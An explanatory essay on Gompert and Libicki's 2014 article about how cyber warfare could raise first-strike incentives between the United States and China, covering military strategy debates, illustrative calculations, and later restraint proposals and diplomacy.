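# Gompert and Libicki's "Cyber Warfare and Sino-American Crisis Instability" (2014)

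## What did the article ask, and what is crisis instability?

*Cyber Warfare and Sino-American Crisis Instability* is a sixteen-page article by David Gompert and Martin Libicki, published in the August–September 2014 issue of *Survival*, a journal of international security. It examines whether the prospect of cyber warfare gives the United States, China or both more reason to strike first in a crisis. Gompert had been acting Director of National Intelligence in 2010 and was an adjunct senior fellow at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation. Libicki had written a RAND study of crisis and escalation in cyberspace in 2012.

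Before turning to cyber warfare, Gompert and Libicki claimed that China's military strategy and the American response to it already met the "classic criterion" for crisis instability, because the state that attacked first would gain an important advantage in the fighting. A crisis over Korea, Taiwan or the East or South China Sea could therefore set off a war that neither country would rationally want. This account relies on the article's two opening paragraphs, which set out its thesis and plan, and on what Gompert was writing about China in the same years.

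### How fear of an attack can cause one

A crisis here means a confrontation that seriously threatens the vital interests of two states, that both expect to end soon, and that sharply raises the risk of war. The definition comes from Avery Goldstein's *First Things First* (2013), and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) adopted it to study US-Chinese escalation.

Crisis instability is a situation in which each side gains by attacking first, so fear of an attack can itself cause war. This gain, called the first-strike advantage, is the difference in military outcome between striking first and being struck first. Pre-emption is attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. A government that does not want war may still pre-empt if it thinks war is coming anyway.

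Invented figures can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a government prefers peace, which it values at 0, to war, which it values at −60 if it strikes first and −100 if it is struck first. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, waiting is worth −100*p* on average, so waiting is the worse choice once *p* passes 0.6. If faster and more accurate missiles improve the first striker's result to −20, that threshold falls to 0.2. In general, the threshold is (P − F)/(P − S), where P is the value of peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first. With no first-strike advantage, F equals S, the threshold is 1, and striking first is never the better choice. The rival government can make the same calculation, and knowing that its opponent is making it too gives it a reason to raise its own estimate of *p*.

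The same arithmetic shows that the "classic criterion" does not settle whether a government will attack. A first-strike advantage lowers the threshold for attack, but the threshold also depends on how bad any war would be. Adding 1,000 points of damage to both kinds of war, to represent the chance that the fighting turns nuclear, raises the threshold in the first example from 0.6 to about 0.96. Two nuclear-armed states can therefore have a large military incentive to strike first and still be far from doing so.

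Scholars of international relations usually trace the idea of crisis instability to July 1914, as the historian Francis Gavin observes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*. Nuclear strategists then built a theory on it. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, summarizes their view of stability as the belief that the superpowers would be less likely to fight if they protected their weapons for use in retaliation. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, give the other side of this standard Cold War argument, which is that vulnerable weapons invite attack. A missile submarine that nobody can find removes both sides' reason to strike quickly.

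A cyber attack disrupts, corrupts or destroys computer systems or the things they control, while cyber espionage only collects information. Preparation (in full, operational preparation of the environment) means entering and studying an opponent's networks in order to be able to attack them later. Its purposes include finding a system's vulnerabilities and assuring access to it "during anticipated hostilities", according to a 2010 Pentagon memorandum quoted by Buchanan and Cunningham. Preparation need not break anything, and a defender who discovers an intruder will often struggle to tell whether the intruder is preparing an attack or only spying. The intruder's purpose may also change. There is some evidence that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 went in to spy and only later turned to sabotage.

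That ambiguity matters because of inadvertent escalation. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one party considers significant. It is inadvertent when the party that caused it did not see its own act as escalatory. If an intelligence service enters a rival's command network only to listen, and this provokes a missile strike, the service has escalated inadvertently. The missile strike, an example of what soldiers call kinetic force, is deliberate.

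### Missiles, carriers and runways

Cold War theory dealt with nuclear arsenals, which their owners could hide or harden. The forces in the western Pacific in 2014 were mostly conventional, and many were in the open. Gompert and Libicki argued that the core of the problem was that each side aimed its forces at the other's and could damage them within days or hours. Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola called this "conventional counterforce" in *War with China* (2016).

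The Chinese weapons at issue were those that could keep American forces at a distance, which the Pentagon called "anti-access/area denial" weapons. Gompert wrote in *Sea Power and American Interests in the Western Pacific* (2013) that China saw American sea power in East Asian waters as a threat and was responding with anti-ship missiles, submarines and a growing fleet. Targeting technology favoured the challenger, because surface ships, especially aircraft carriers, were becoming easier to find and hit. Cheng noted in *The U.S. Needs an Integrated Approach* (2014) that much of the public discussion in the United States focused on one new weapon, the anti-ship ballistic missile. The submarines were at least as serious a threat. Stars and Stripes, in *Study: US Needs More Subs, Fewer Carriers*, reported that RAND, about a year after the article, counted 37 modern diesel submarines in China's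 fleet, up from 2 in 1996, and that all but four carried cruise missiles as well as torpedoes. The RAND analysts judged that American carriers would be at significant risk in a war over Taiwan in 2017, and at less risk in one over the Spratly Islands, farther south. They also considered American air bases vulnerable to Chinese missiles.

The American answer was to attack the system the missile depended on. A missile can hit a moving ship only if sensors find the ship, a command centre passes on its position and a launcher survives to fire. Planners call this sequence the kill chain. In the commentary *Escalation Cause* (2013), Gompert and his RAND colleague Terrence Kelly argued that the sooner American forces broke the chain, the less damage they would suffer, so they would have to hit its parts before those parts had done much harm. Apart from ships at sea and satellites in orbit, all of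 those parts were in China itself.

Gompert and Kelly then considered how the same plan would look from Beijing. The Chinese military already leaned towards striking American forces early if hostilities had begun or seemed imminent. It could see that the American capabilities worked best early, and it had watched the United States open two wars against Iraq with strikes of this kind. Its incentive to attack before those capabilities came into play would grow, and China might feel obliged to launch large cyber and anti-satellite attacks in self-defence even if it had not planned a war. This is the same feedback as in the arithmetic above. The evidence about China is the weak point, because Gompert and Kelly inferred it from Chinese military writings. These show what officers think is advantageous, but political leaders may decide otherwise. Still, the Center for a New American Security, a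 Washington think tank, reached a similar view in *First Strike* (2017), concluding that a pre-emptive missile strike on American bases in the region "could be a real possibility", particularly if China thought it had failed to deter a major American intervention.

The political scientist Goldstein had given the closest earlier account of the danger. He thought the more immediate risk was a crisis between the United States and a still weaker China, whereas most writing about China's rise concerned a future in which it had caught up. Based on a comparison with US-Soviet relations in the Cold War, *First Things First* concludes that a serious crisis might be both more likely and more dangerous than people expected. It also concludes that the pressure to escalate would be highest at the start, when diplomats had had the least time to work.

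One example from Goldstein's 2013 *Foreign Affairs* essay shows how this could happen without a grand plan for a first strike. Chinese attack submarines have only a few narrow routes from their home waters to the deep ocean. American forces are better at hunting them once they are out, where the water is quieter and American aircraft control the skies, but some would survive and threaten American ships. The United States would therefore be tempted to sink them on their way out early in a crisis, since it would lose this brief opportunity if it waited for diplomacy.

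According to the abstract of Goldstein's 2012 talk, also called *First Things First* and posted by the USC US-China Institute, such incentives "do not make instability inevitable". The case for crisis instability in 2014 was inferred from weapons, geography and doctrine, and no one had seen these incentives operate between two fully armed rivals. Buchanan and Cunningham note that the last serious military crisis between the two countries was the 2001 collision of a Chinese fighter with an American surveillance aircraft, before either had developed offensive cyber forces.

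### Air-Sea Battle and its critics

The American plan was called Air-Sea Battle, and by 2014 Washington had been arguing about it for several years. *Why AirSea Battle?* (2010), published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another think tank, made the case for such a concept. It argued that the United States had projected power more or less unchallenged since the Soviet collapse, and that this period was almost certainly ending. The heads of the Air Force and the Navy also argued for the concept in *Air-Sea Battle* (2012), an essay for the magazine *The American Interest*. They wrote that if America seemed unable to overcome an adversary's anti-access weapons, its friends might come to terms with the aggressor or arm themselves, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Department of Defense's unclassified summary, *Air-Sea Battle* (2013), presents the concept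 as a way to reduce risk and preserve American freedom of action. Another Department of Defense statement is blunter and describes an attack in depth to "disrupt, destroy and defeat" the opposing systems.

The service chiefs feared that weakness would tempt China and unsettle allies over the long run, while the critics feared what could happen in the first days of a crisis. Both can be right, which is why Gompert and Kelly did not propose scrapping Air-Sea Battle. They thought its capabilities were worth having but wanted strikes on Chinese territory to be a last resort.

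Their own proposal had two parts. The first was to spread American forces among many small, mobile, long-range and elusive platforms, including drones. These would be harder to hit, so a Chinese first strike would gain little and the Americans would not need to pre-empt it. The second was to use anti-access weapons against whoever tried to project force in the region. The United States and its partners would deploy their own missiles, air defences and submarines to stop an invasion as it happened, and could hold their fire until aggression was certain or under way.

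T.X. Hammes, a researcher at the National Defense University, went further in *Offshore Control* (2012). He complained that Air-Sea Battle did not explain how a war with China would end, and proposed a distant blockade instead. American submarines and mines would close the waters inside the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Other forces would help allies defend the chain. Outside it, mostly beyond the reach of Chinese weapons, the United States would turn back the big tankers and container ships that China's economy depends on. No operation would enter Chinese airspace. The aim was a stalemate through economic exhaustion, after which the Communist Party could declare that it had taught the enemy a lesson and stop fighting.

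Offshore Control would remove most of the American incentive to strike early, because a blockade that takes years to work gains nothing from an attack in the first hour. It would do less to reduce China's incentive. Hammes assumed that China would start the war, and China would still have reason to hit the ships and air defences along the island chain first. Dispersal would address China's incentive more directly, but Gompert conceded that it could take decades. A dispersed fleet also relies more on its networks than a concentrated one does, and he acknowledged that it might still be vulnerable to Chinese cyber warfare.

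In their 2014 article, Gompert and Libicki argued that American strategists should have been debating whether the prospect of cyber warfare made one or both sides more inclined to strike first, but were not. This slightly overstated the neglect. Hammes had listed among the assumptions of Offshore Control that a first strike in space or cyberspace brings major advantages, and had called any plan that relies heavily on either domain "inherently destabilizing in a crisis". Gompert and Kelly had warned that Air-Sea Battle would push each country towards opening a war with cyber attacks. But these were short passages in arguments about other subjects, and neither text worked out how a cyber conflict might start or turn into a shooting war.

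Gompert and Libicki blamed the gap on analysts who had given too little weight to how cyber warfare could help prepare the battlespace, and to how a cyber conflict could begin and set off regular war. They offered the article as a first step towards filling it. They discussed the underlying Sino-American problem first, then how cyber warfare affects crisis stability between any two states, then how it affects the US-Chinese case in particular, and finally the measures that might reduce the danger.

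## Why might cyber warfare make striking first more attractive?

Gompert and Libicki described two ways cyber warfare could lead to a shooting war. In the first, a state prepares the battlespace by using cyber attacks to blind or delay the opposing forces, then hits them with missiles and aircraft while they are still in disarray. In the second, a cyber conflict begins separately, perhaps with neither side planning a war, and escalates when the victim of a cyber attack becomes the first to use armed force.

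Those two routes come from the article, as does the claim that both countries were increasingly committed to cyber warfare. Its opening does not settle whether this makes a first strike more likely. The supporting premises come from other work by Gompert and especially Libicki, and from later writers. Modern forces depend on networks, which a cyber attack can temporarily disable. Such an attack works best as a surprise. It looks cheap and bloodless enough to try early, and the victim may take it for the start of a war.

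### Blinding an opponent first

Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, used air-defence radar to explain how militaries depend on networks. The operator of an old analogue set has to interpret a difficult display and can take only a few targets from headquarters. A digital upgrade of one such system, the SA-3, raises its advertised chance of destroying a target from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. But it also adds software, hardware and network links that an enemy can attack, and its crews may lose the skill to override a deception by hand. In 2007 Israeli aircraft entered Syrian airspace without any reaction from fairly competent air defences, and later reports suggested that Israel may have shut them down with a cyber attack.

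American forces have the same problem on a larger scale. The F-35 fighter collects and shares targeting data for other aircraft, and a networked logistics system manages its maintenance. A team of US Navy cyber experts testing that system broke in undetected. Schneider concluded that dependence on networks gives both sides a reason to strike first. A weaker state expects to lose unless it cripples its opponent's networks. The stronger state cannot fight well without those networks, so it is tempted to destroy the weaker state's weapons before they can damage them.

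Libicki (2014) had already argued, in *Why Cyber War Will Not and Should Not Have Its Grand Strategist*, that the damage from cyber warfare has an upper limit. Armed forces had no digital networks before the 1960s, so the worst a cyber attack can do is return them to that condition, as long as they have something to revert to. Cyber warfare therefore cannot matter more than networking does, and precautions such as isolating a network or accepting only digitally signed updates should keep the damage well below that limit.

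Libicki and Schneider differ on whether a military would have older methods to revert to. Schneider worried about the "digitally-dependent" military, which has given them up. She thought that few states, if any, had become fully dependent by 2016, but that the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving in that direction. Libicki argued that a military would have to badly underestimate the danger to end up in that position, and would be unlikely to make the same mistake twice. His argument is somewhat reassuring about the long-run importance of cyber warfare, but less so about a first strike, because a first strike has to work only once.

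Cyber attacks depend on surprise, so their timing matters. A cyber attack exploits a mistake in the target's system, and once the defenders understand how the attack works, they can usually block it. Libicki inferred that attackers who have planted code in a network must use it quickly or not at all. Victims also reverse most of the effects within hours or days of discovery, so a commander who wants to benefit must follow up in that time. Libicki warned that a powerful cyber attack could lead to other military action, whether or not that action was appropriate or ready.

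The pressure to strike early varies. Hackers sell software flaws to governments and other buyers, and Libicki estimated that a flaw sold this way stays unknown to anyone else for roughly a year, long compared with most crises. But defenders search harder in a crisis, as *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes, so the flaw's useful life probably shortens just when leaders are deciding whether to exploit it. In an extract from his later book *Cyberspace in Peace and War*, printed by the Indian defence magazine FORCE, Libicki added that states may save some attacks for targets that appear later in a war. Intelligence services may also prefer to keep listening. He expected early use mainly from governments that believe in surprise and bet on a quick win.

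Two states armed only with cyber weapons would have much less reason to strike first than two states armed with missiles. A missile can destroy another missile before launch, which makes it urgent to fire first, but RAND's *War with China* observes that a cyber attack does not reduce the victim's ability to launch cyber attacks of its own. A cyber attack creates a first-strike advantage by leaving the victim's ships, aircraft and missiles exposed.

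### How much difference could it make?

An example that is not in the article shows why the size of the effect matters. It uses the same arithmetic as the earlier example of pre-emption. Suppose a government assigns a loss of 0 to avoiding war, 60 to a war in which it strikes first and 80 to a war in which it is struck first. Striking first then gives the lower expected loss once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 60/80, or 75%. Cyber attack lowers the loss from striking first, because the enemy is blinded, and raises the loss from being struck first, because the government may be blinded itself.

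| Case | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Striking pays once the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cyber attack | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Effective cyber attack | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Unreliable cyber attack | 58 | 82 | about 71% |

A cyber attack makes striking first much more attractive only if it is likely to work. Governments will find it hard to know this in advance, because a full test on the enemy's working network would reveal the attack.

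Each side's knowledge of the other's threshold can then make a strike more likely. Suppose both governments put the chance of attack at 45%. Both would wait in all three cases. But if both believe in effective cyber attacks, each knows that its rival will strike once the rival's estimate passes 50%, which is only five points away. Without cyber weapons, the margin was much wider. The narrow margin gives each government a reason to raise its own estimate, perhaps to 48%, and the other, expecting this, has a reason to do the same. A few rounds of this reasoning could carry both past 50% before either had moved any forces. A government with good evidence that its rival wants to avoid war can lower its estimate instead, and a threshold of 71% leaves more time for such evidence to arrive.

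The overall economic cost of war discourages striking first. In RAND's study, Gompert and colleagues estimated that a severe war lasting a year would cut China's gross domestic product by 25–35% and America's by 5–10%. A country would bear much of that loss whoever struck first, so the prospect of it makes leaders less willing to start a war, as the risk of nuclear war does. Gompert and colleagues therefore thought a premeditated war improbable. The danger they described was a crisis in which leaders had come to think war was likely anyway.

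### Libicki's Taiwan scenario

The extract in FORCE describes in detail how a cyber attack could prepare the battlefield. Taiwan moves towards independence, and China decides to take the island. China assumes that the United States will intervene, so it tries to delay American forces crossing the Pacific until the war is over or Chinese troops are securely ashore. It does this by attacking American military information systems, hoping to turn their data into gibberish. One possible target is the data used to schedule the deployment of forces. James Mulvenon, an authority on Chinese cyber warfare, had argued before 2000 that China might corrupt these data through the Pentagon's unclassified network.

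In a more complicated version, China attacks the networks but holds back its kinetic forces while it assesses the effect. Listening posts already placed in unclassified American networks help it judge how badly the attack has disrupted the deployment. If the delay is long enough, China starts fighting; otherwise, it may stand down and deal with the consequences later, "perhaps by denying everything".

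Striking first with a cyber attack can look attractive because the attack kills nobody, may stay out of the news, and seems to leave the attacker a way out. In another 2014 article, published a few months before the *Survival* article, Libicki had seen little reason not to use cyber attacks against military targets, since they merely replaced lethal means with nonlethal ones. A footnote made an exception for the "not fully explored stability impacts" of opening a kinetic war with a cyber attack, the subject that the *Survival* article took up.

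American commanders who found their deployment data corrupted during a Taiwan crisis would have to guess whether an invasion was coming, and they might not wait to find out. Chinese leaders could also misjudge how well their own cyber attack would work. Libicki thought that whether they believed it would work might matter more than whether it would. If they were wrong, American forces would fight through the disruption, but the war would already have started. In the illustration, leaders who wrongly believe a cyber attack would be effective act on a threshold of 50% even if the true threshold is 71%.

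Libicki's alarm about Taiwan may seem inconsistent with his 2014 view that cyber war is not "nearly as revolutionary as airpower has been". He argued that aircraft improved year after year against fixed laws of physics, whereas hackers face defenders who can remove the flaws they rely on. He expected cyber attacks to make a real but modest contribution to warfare.

The two positions are mostly consistent. Cyber attacks need not revolutionise warfare to delay a fleet by a few days, and that modest, temporary effect may be enough if an invasion plan depends on those days. The positions are less consistent about mistaken beliefs. In 2014 Libicki accepted that American and Chinese officials might overestimate cyber war, but he treated this as a temporary problem that events would correct, and in the Taiwan scenario the correction comes through a war. If cyber attacks are as limited as he thought,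 a realistic threshold for the *Survival* article is closer to 71% than to 50%, and cyber warfare aggravates an instability that missiles and geography had already created.

### Breaking in before the crisis

An attack like the one on Taiwan's rescuers could not be improvised. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* gives the example of Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which followed months if not years of reconnaissance. The security company Kaspersky found evidence of earlier code that had spied on Iranian targets, and the attackers used what they learned to manipulate the centrifuges in very specific ways. The resulting code was useful almost exclusively against Iran and would not have worked on North Korean centrifuges.

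The 2015 blackout in Ukraine followed the same pattern. A detailed review found that the attackers' greatest strength was their capacity for long-term reconnaissance, not their tools or expertise. That capacity let them coordinate a multistage attack on several sites. According to Libicki's article, NATO did not use cyber attacks against Libya's air defences in 2011, largely because nobody had foreseen the campaign months ahead and prepared for it. Attacks that need no such preparation, such as the Iranian operations that flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012, do little damage.

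A government that wants the option of a serious cyber attack must break into its rival's networks in peacetime. By the time a crisis begins, each country may have intruders in the other's important systems, and each will be searching its own. A defender that finds an intruder would ideally identify who is responsible, work out the purpose and clean the network, but an attack could come before it finishes. The defender might then use its forces while it can still control them, so the intrusion could set off a conventional war before either side had disrupted any computers.

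American officials have been quick to assume the worst about a cyber intrusion. In 1998, during tension with Iraq, intruders entered US military logistics and communications networks in a case known as Solar Sunrise. The general in charge of information operations for the Joint Staff worried that they could disrupt a deployment. Several parts of the government prepared to respond before investigators traced the break-in to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. No one used force, and officials were not under the time pressure of a crisis with another great power. The case is evidence that intrusions can cause alarm and that officials may blame the wrong party, but not that alarm leads to war.

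Libicki doubted that a state could pre-empt a cyber attack. Hackers have very little that a strike could destroy, and it is even harder to tell who is preparing an attack than who has carried one out. The danger of a first strike remains, because a frightened government could instead hit the ships and missile batteries that it expected the cyber attack to help.

A cyber conflict could also spread through civilian companies. According to RAND's study, American forces might rely on commercial logistics firms whose systems are open and perhaps connected to the internet. A Chinese attack on those firms would serve a military purpose, but Americans could see it as an attack on their economy. The study described the "firebreak" between military and civilian targets as potentially weak. RAND also expected China to attack the American homeland only through cyberspace.

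### Why the two countries differ

The United States is more exposed to cyber attack than China, partly because its reinforcements have to cross the Pacific. In 2014 Libicki also judged every other military to be less digitised and so less susceptible to cyber attack, although he thought their equipment might be easier to break into. China would be fighting close to home, so it had more to gain from a cyber attack that delayed American forces. The United States would be tempted to strike early more by fear of losing its own networks.

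*War with China* restates the 2014 argument in similar terms. According to Gompert and colleagues, Chinese planners saw the American command, communications and surveillance systems as a critical weakness and were acquiring cyber and anti-satellite weapons to attack them. They described an "extreme penalty" for letting one's forces be struck before they strike, and expected both sides' networks to become more vulnerable by 2025.

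Chinese military writing gives this some support. Schneider quotes the 2015 edition of the Chinese military text *The Science of Military Strategy*: "whoever seizes the initiative in cyberspace will win the initiative in war". In *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?*, Kania (2016) found a consistent "first strike" approach to information and cyber warfare in the writings of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). She also found that PLA writers treated peacetime reconnaissance as "generally just the preparation for probable future cyber attack operations". American law separates the authority to spy from the authority to attack, but these writers described switching from one to the other at the press of a button. An American defender who had read them would have reason to treat any Chinese intruder as a potential attacker.

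Libicki noted that some Chinese authors wanted cyber attacks to come as a complete surprise, while others wanted to use them for deterrence. A military cannot easily do both, because deterrence requires the enemy to know about the attacks beforehand.

More recent scholarship emphasises coercion. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham, in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), argues that China sought offensive cyber weapons after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which many Chinese leaders still believe was deliberate. China could not match American conventional forces, and its leaders doubted that a threat to use nuclear weapons first would be credible. Cyber attacks on a more digitally dependent opponent could give China leverage quickly and cheaply. At first China's cyber forces were disorganised, and their operators had considerable freedom. From about 2010, as China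 became more dependent on digital networks and had more to lose from retaliation, its leaders moved to what Cunningham calls "calibrated escalation", with tighter control over the risks.

Her account weakens the argument that China would automatically strike first. Tighter control makes it less likely that a hacker will start a war without orders, and China's growing dependence gives its leaders a reason for caution they lacked in 1999. She also told ChinaTalk's *China's Nuclear Shadow* that open sources cannot reveal China's war plans or what its leaders would choose in a crisis over Taiwan.

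Coercion is also dangerous because it works by raising the risk of escalation. A government that uses cyber attacks to make an opponent back down may want to launch them before fighting starts, and American officials might not be able to tell such an attack from one meant to prepare for a missile strike.

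## What restraint did the authors propose, and what came of it?

The last part of Gompert and Libicki's article considers measures to reduce the risks of instability and conflict, but its opening does not list them. Three years earlier, Gompert had set out a detailed plan in *The Paradox of Power* (2011), written with Phillip Saunders, a specialist on the Chinese military at the National Defense University in Washington. The article's measures may differ from that plan. Libicki had some influence on the plan, since Gompert and Saunders thanked him for his ideas in the book's acknowledgements.

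### Promises not to attack first

Gompert and Saunders called for mutual restraint, in which each rival limits itself because both are vulnerable. The technology and trade that had made the United States and China powerful had also exposed them to nuclear attack, attack in space and cyberattack. Attacking was easier than defending in all three domains. Launching a replacement satellite cost as much as launching 3.75 missiles able to destroy one. Sophisticated network-defence software had 5 to 10 million lines of code, while malicious software averaged 170 lines.

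Gompert and Libicki argued that neither country could solve this problem by spending more. They also considered a ban on cyber weapons impractical, because nobody could verify it and because the ability to attack networks goes along with the ability to defend them. They therefore proposed that each country keep its weapons and promise not to use them first.

The promises would cover nuclear weapons, interference with the other country's access to space, and attacks on "strategic cyberspace", meaning the networks on which a country's well-being depends, such as those for banking, electricity and air traffic control. They would also protect allies. China already had a policy of not using nuclear weapons first and wanted the United States to adopt one. Gompert and Saunders thought Washington should agree only if China accepted restraint in space and cyberspace too.

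Their proposals for cyberspace were as follows.

| Proposal | Who would act | What it would help prevent |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on networks critical to civilian and economic life, except in retaliation | Both, by agreement | A general cyber war |
| No attacks on military or intelligence networks in peacetime, apart from spying | Both, by agreement | A surprise attack that disables the other side's forces |
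| Caution and precision when attacking military networks in wartime | Both, by joint statement | Accidental harm to civilian networks |
| Political approval for attacks that could harm civilians | Each government, over its own forces | Escalation by military commanders |
| Talks between civilian leaders and military commanders | Both | Misreading the other side's intentions |

The peacetime ban on attacking military networks most directly addresses the danger that Gompert and Libicki later described, a cyber attack that blinds an opponent just before a missile strike. The ban would end once fighting began, because Gompert and Saunders thought neither military would give up such attacks in combat. They also suggested that the United States could promise not to wage cyber war until someone had committed aggression, if China promised the same. They hoped this would discourage China from launching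 cyber attacks in a crisis before any shooting began.

Both promises would be weakest in a crisis, when they mattered most, because a government that expects war within hours loses little by breaking its word and may gain the first-strike advantage. Gompert and Saunders accepted that restraint "doomed to fail in crises is hardly worth having", and they relied on fear of retaliation to make it last.

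### Would fear of retaliation be enough?

The threat of retaliation is more convincing against an attack on banks than against an attack on a fleet's command network. Gompert and Saunders cited government estimates that a cyber attack could cost the American economy from $70 billion to more than $900 billion. They thought China had as much to fear, or soon would. Its trade equaled about 40% of its economy and relied on data links, and a sharp economic shock could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The victim of an economic attack could also still reply in kind.

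Gompert and Saunders saw little reason to think that fear of retaliation would stop either country from attacking the other's military networks in a war over Taiwan. Disabling those networks might decide the outcome, and the victim would probably be attacking the other side's networks anyway. Both authors also noted that each country might want to strike first. The threat of retaliation that protects civilian networks therefore does much less to prevent the attacks that create a first-strike advantage.

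Retaliation also requires some idea of who attacked. Gompert and Saunders argued that only a few states could mount a very large attack, that it would probably come during a crisis, and that the crisis would indicate who was responsible. The United States would not need to be certain, because the attacker would have to bet that American doubts would prevent a response. This reasoning is fairly persuasive for a huge attack but less so for an intrusion, which may be all that defenders find in the first days of a crisis. In the 1998 Solar Sunrise case, tension with Iraq made a break-in by teenagers look far more sinister than it was.

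### Spying and shared networks

The plan exempted espionage because all major states spy and a ban would be hard to enforce. But a promise not to attack leaves the intruder in place, and the defender has to trust the promise.

Explicit reassurance would not help much. As Buchanan and Cunningham explain in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, intruders cannot reveal which networks they have entered without helping the defender force them out. They could also change their purpose after offering reassurance.

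A similar difficulty arises in wartime because military and civilian traffic often runs through the same equipment, so an attack on a command network may spread to a bank. Gompert and Saunders wanted a firebreak that would keep a military cyber war from becoming a general one. They gave the example of a server that supports both military and civilian networks. Bombing it would disable all of them, whereas a virus based on excellent intelligence might disable only a military one. Commanders could attack an isolated military network on their own authority, but any attack likely to hurt civilians would need approval from political leaders.

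But such precision requires more spying in peacetime, so the better each side prepares to spare the other's civilians, the more intruders each is likely to find in its own networks when a crisis comes.

A firebreak could also make war look more tolerable. Gompert and Saunders acknowledged that China might become bolder in East Asia if it no longer feared escalation, an effect known as decoupling. The invented figures used earlier show how this could happen. With effective cyber attacks, a government lost 50 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so striking first was the better choice once the chance of an enemy attack passed 50%. If any war also led to a general cyber war that added 100 to either loss, the losses would become 150 and 200, and the threshold would rise to 75%. A reliable firebreak would remove the extra loss and return the threshold to 50%.

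Avoiding a general cyber war may well be worth that risk, but a firebreak does not reduce the advantage of striking first. To offset decoupling, Gompert and Saunders recommended stronger conventional deterrence, including the ability to strike military targets on the Chinese mainland. By 2013, however, Gompert was warning that such strikes give both sides a reason to move early.

### Persuading the weaker side

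Gompert and Saunders expected the PLA to object to their plan because attacks on satellites and computer networks might be its only way to offset American military strength, and so its best chance of avoiding defeat. Few of the analysts they interviewed in Beijing seemed aware that economic growth was making China more vulnerable to such attacks as well.

Gompert and Libicki thought China's political leaders would eventually see the danger and overrule the military. To encourage this, they argued, the United States should keep effective cyber and anti-satellite weapons, make clear that it would retaliate, and refuse to promise unilateral nuclear restraint, and it would need to be patient. Fiona Cunningham's later account of how China's leaders tightened control over their cyber forces partly supports this expectation, though those leaders could still order the forces to attack first.

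### What the two governments did

Official talks began before the 2014 article appeared. In 2011 the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, called for a dialogue with China on nuclear, space and cyber issues, and a first discussion that May dealt mainly with cyber. By 2013 a cyber dialogue between the two governments covering military affairs seemed possible. In 2014 Chuck Hagel, by then defence secretary, briefed Chinese officials on American military cyber strategy, but China gave no briefing in return. That same year, the Justice Department derailed the effort by indicting PLA officers for industrial espionage.

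President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2015 renewed hopes for an agreement. As the trip began, the Benton Institute's press digest *Report Stresses Importance of Agreement to Avoid Cyber Conflict* noted that it could produce the two countries' first arms control accord for cyberspace. Xi and President Obama announced a narrower formal commitment that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, to give its companies a commercial advantage. Kania, citing a White House statement, also reported a pledge not to launch cyber attacks on civilian critical infrastructure in peacetime.

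Neither commitment did much about the military reasons to strike first. The one on commercial theft did not cover military networks. The one on infrastructure resembled part of the 2011 plan, but it applied only in peacetime and did not rule out breaking into networks without attacking them. Kania thought the credibility of China's commitments would remain questionable unless diplomacy could change how the PLA thought and operated.

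The United States and China started a dialogue on cyber crime and law enforcement in 2015, but as far as Buchanan and Cunningham knew, they had held no official dialogue on military cyber operations by 2020. They had a hotline for cyber crime and a general defence hotline dating from 2008, but none for a military cyber crisis. The United States and Russia had a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin for cyber matters, as well as channels between their nuclear risk reduction centres and between their computer emergency teams. In a US-Chinese crisis, officials with a general security background would probably have to discuss an intrusion that cyber specialists could interpret better.

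China had several possible reasons for avoiding military talks. Secrecy offered an advantage in war, and the PLA may have felt that its cyber doctrine was not yet mature. Its writers also saw little danger in cyber reconnaissance, which the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* described as unlikely to trigger a crisis or a war.

Political control progressed further, since each government could impose it without the other's agreement. The Obama administration closely managed cyber operations that might cause escalation. The Trump administration loosened those procedures after gaining confidence in America's defences and its ability to identify attackers. In China, military reforms in 2015–16 brought the PLA's cyber spies and attackers into one organisation, the Strategic Support Force. This made it easier for top leaders to prevent unauthorised attacks, but probably also made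 it easier to combine spying with attack.

### Staying out of nuclear command systems

Some experts have proposed a more limited restraint, under which both countries would keep their hackers out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. These systems increasingly rely on digital technology, and no network is perfectly secure. A government that found an intruder there might fear that its enemy was about to disarm it, even if the intruder was only spying. It might then put its nuclear forces on alert or, in the worst case, use them before it lost them.

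This would leave most espionage alone, unlike a ban on all military hacking. Buchanan and Cunningham report that Chinese scholars have endorsed the idea. American and Chinese experts have also worked on the problem together. In *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021) assembled unclassified material that the two countries could use as a basis for discussion.

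This restraint is difficult because nuclear and conventional forces may share command systems. Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) warned that China might hack American networks to slow the arrival of conventional forces and end up inside systems that nuclear forces also use. To avoid this, Chinese hackers would need to know which systems nuclear forces use. Governments keep that information secret, and publishing it would show an enemy which systems to attack.

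China also has more reason to worry about such an intrusion. The United States has thousands more nuclear weapons, as well as precise conventional weapons and missile defences that could threaten China's ability to strike back. In 2011 Gompert and Saunders urged Washington to begin by accepting that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons and had a right to that ability. A decade later, Washington still had not based its relationship with China on that acceptance, though it had done so with Russia.

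### Hackers in civilian infrastructure

In early 2024 two senior American cyber officials, Jen Easterly and Harry Coker, warned that Chinese hackers were shifting to critical infrastructure and could probably cripple it with attacks. The best known of the groups involved is Volt Typhoon. Responsible Statecraft's *Risks are higher than ever for US-China cyber war* cited the warnings when it called for dialogue and better crisis management. If the officials were right, the hackers had found a way around the 2015 undertaking on infrastructure, because they could prepare an attack in peacetime without carrying it out.

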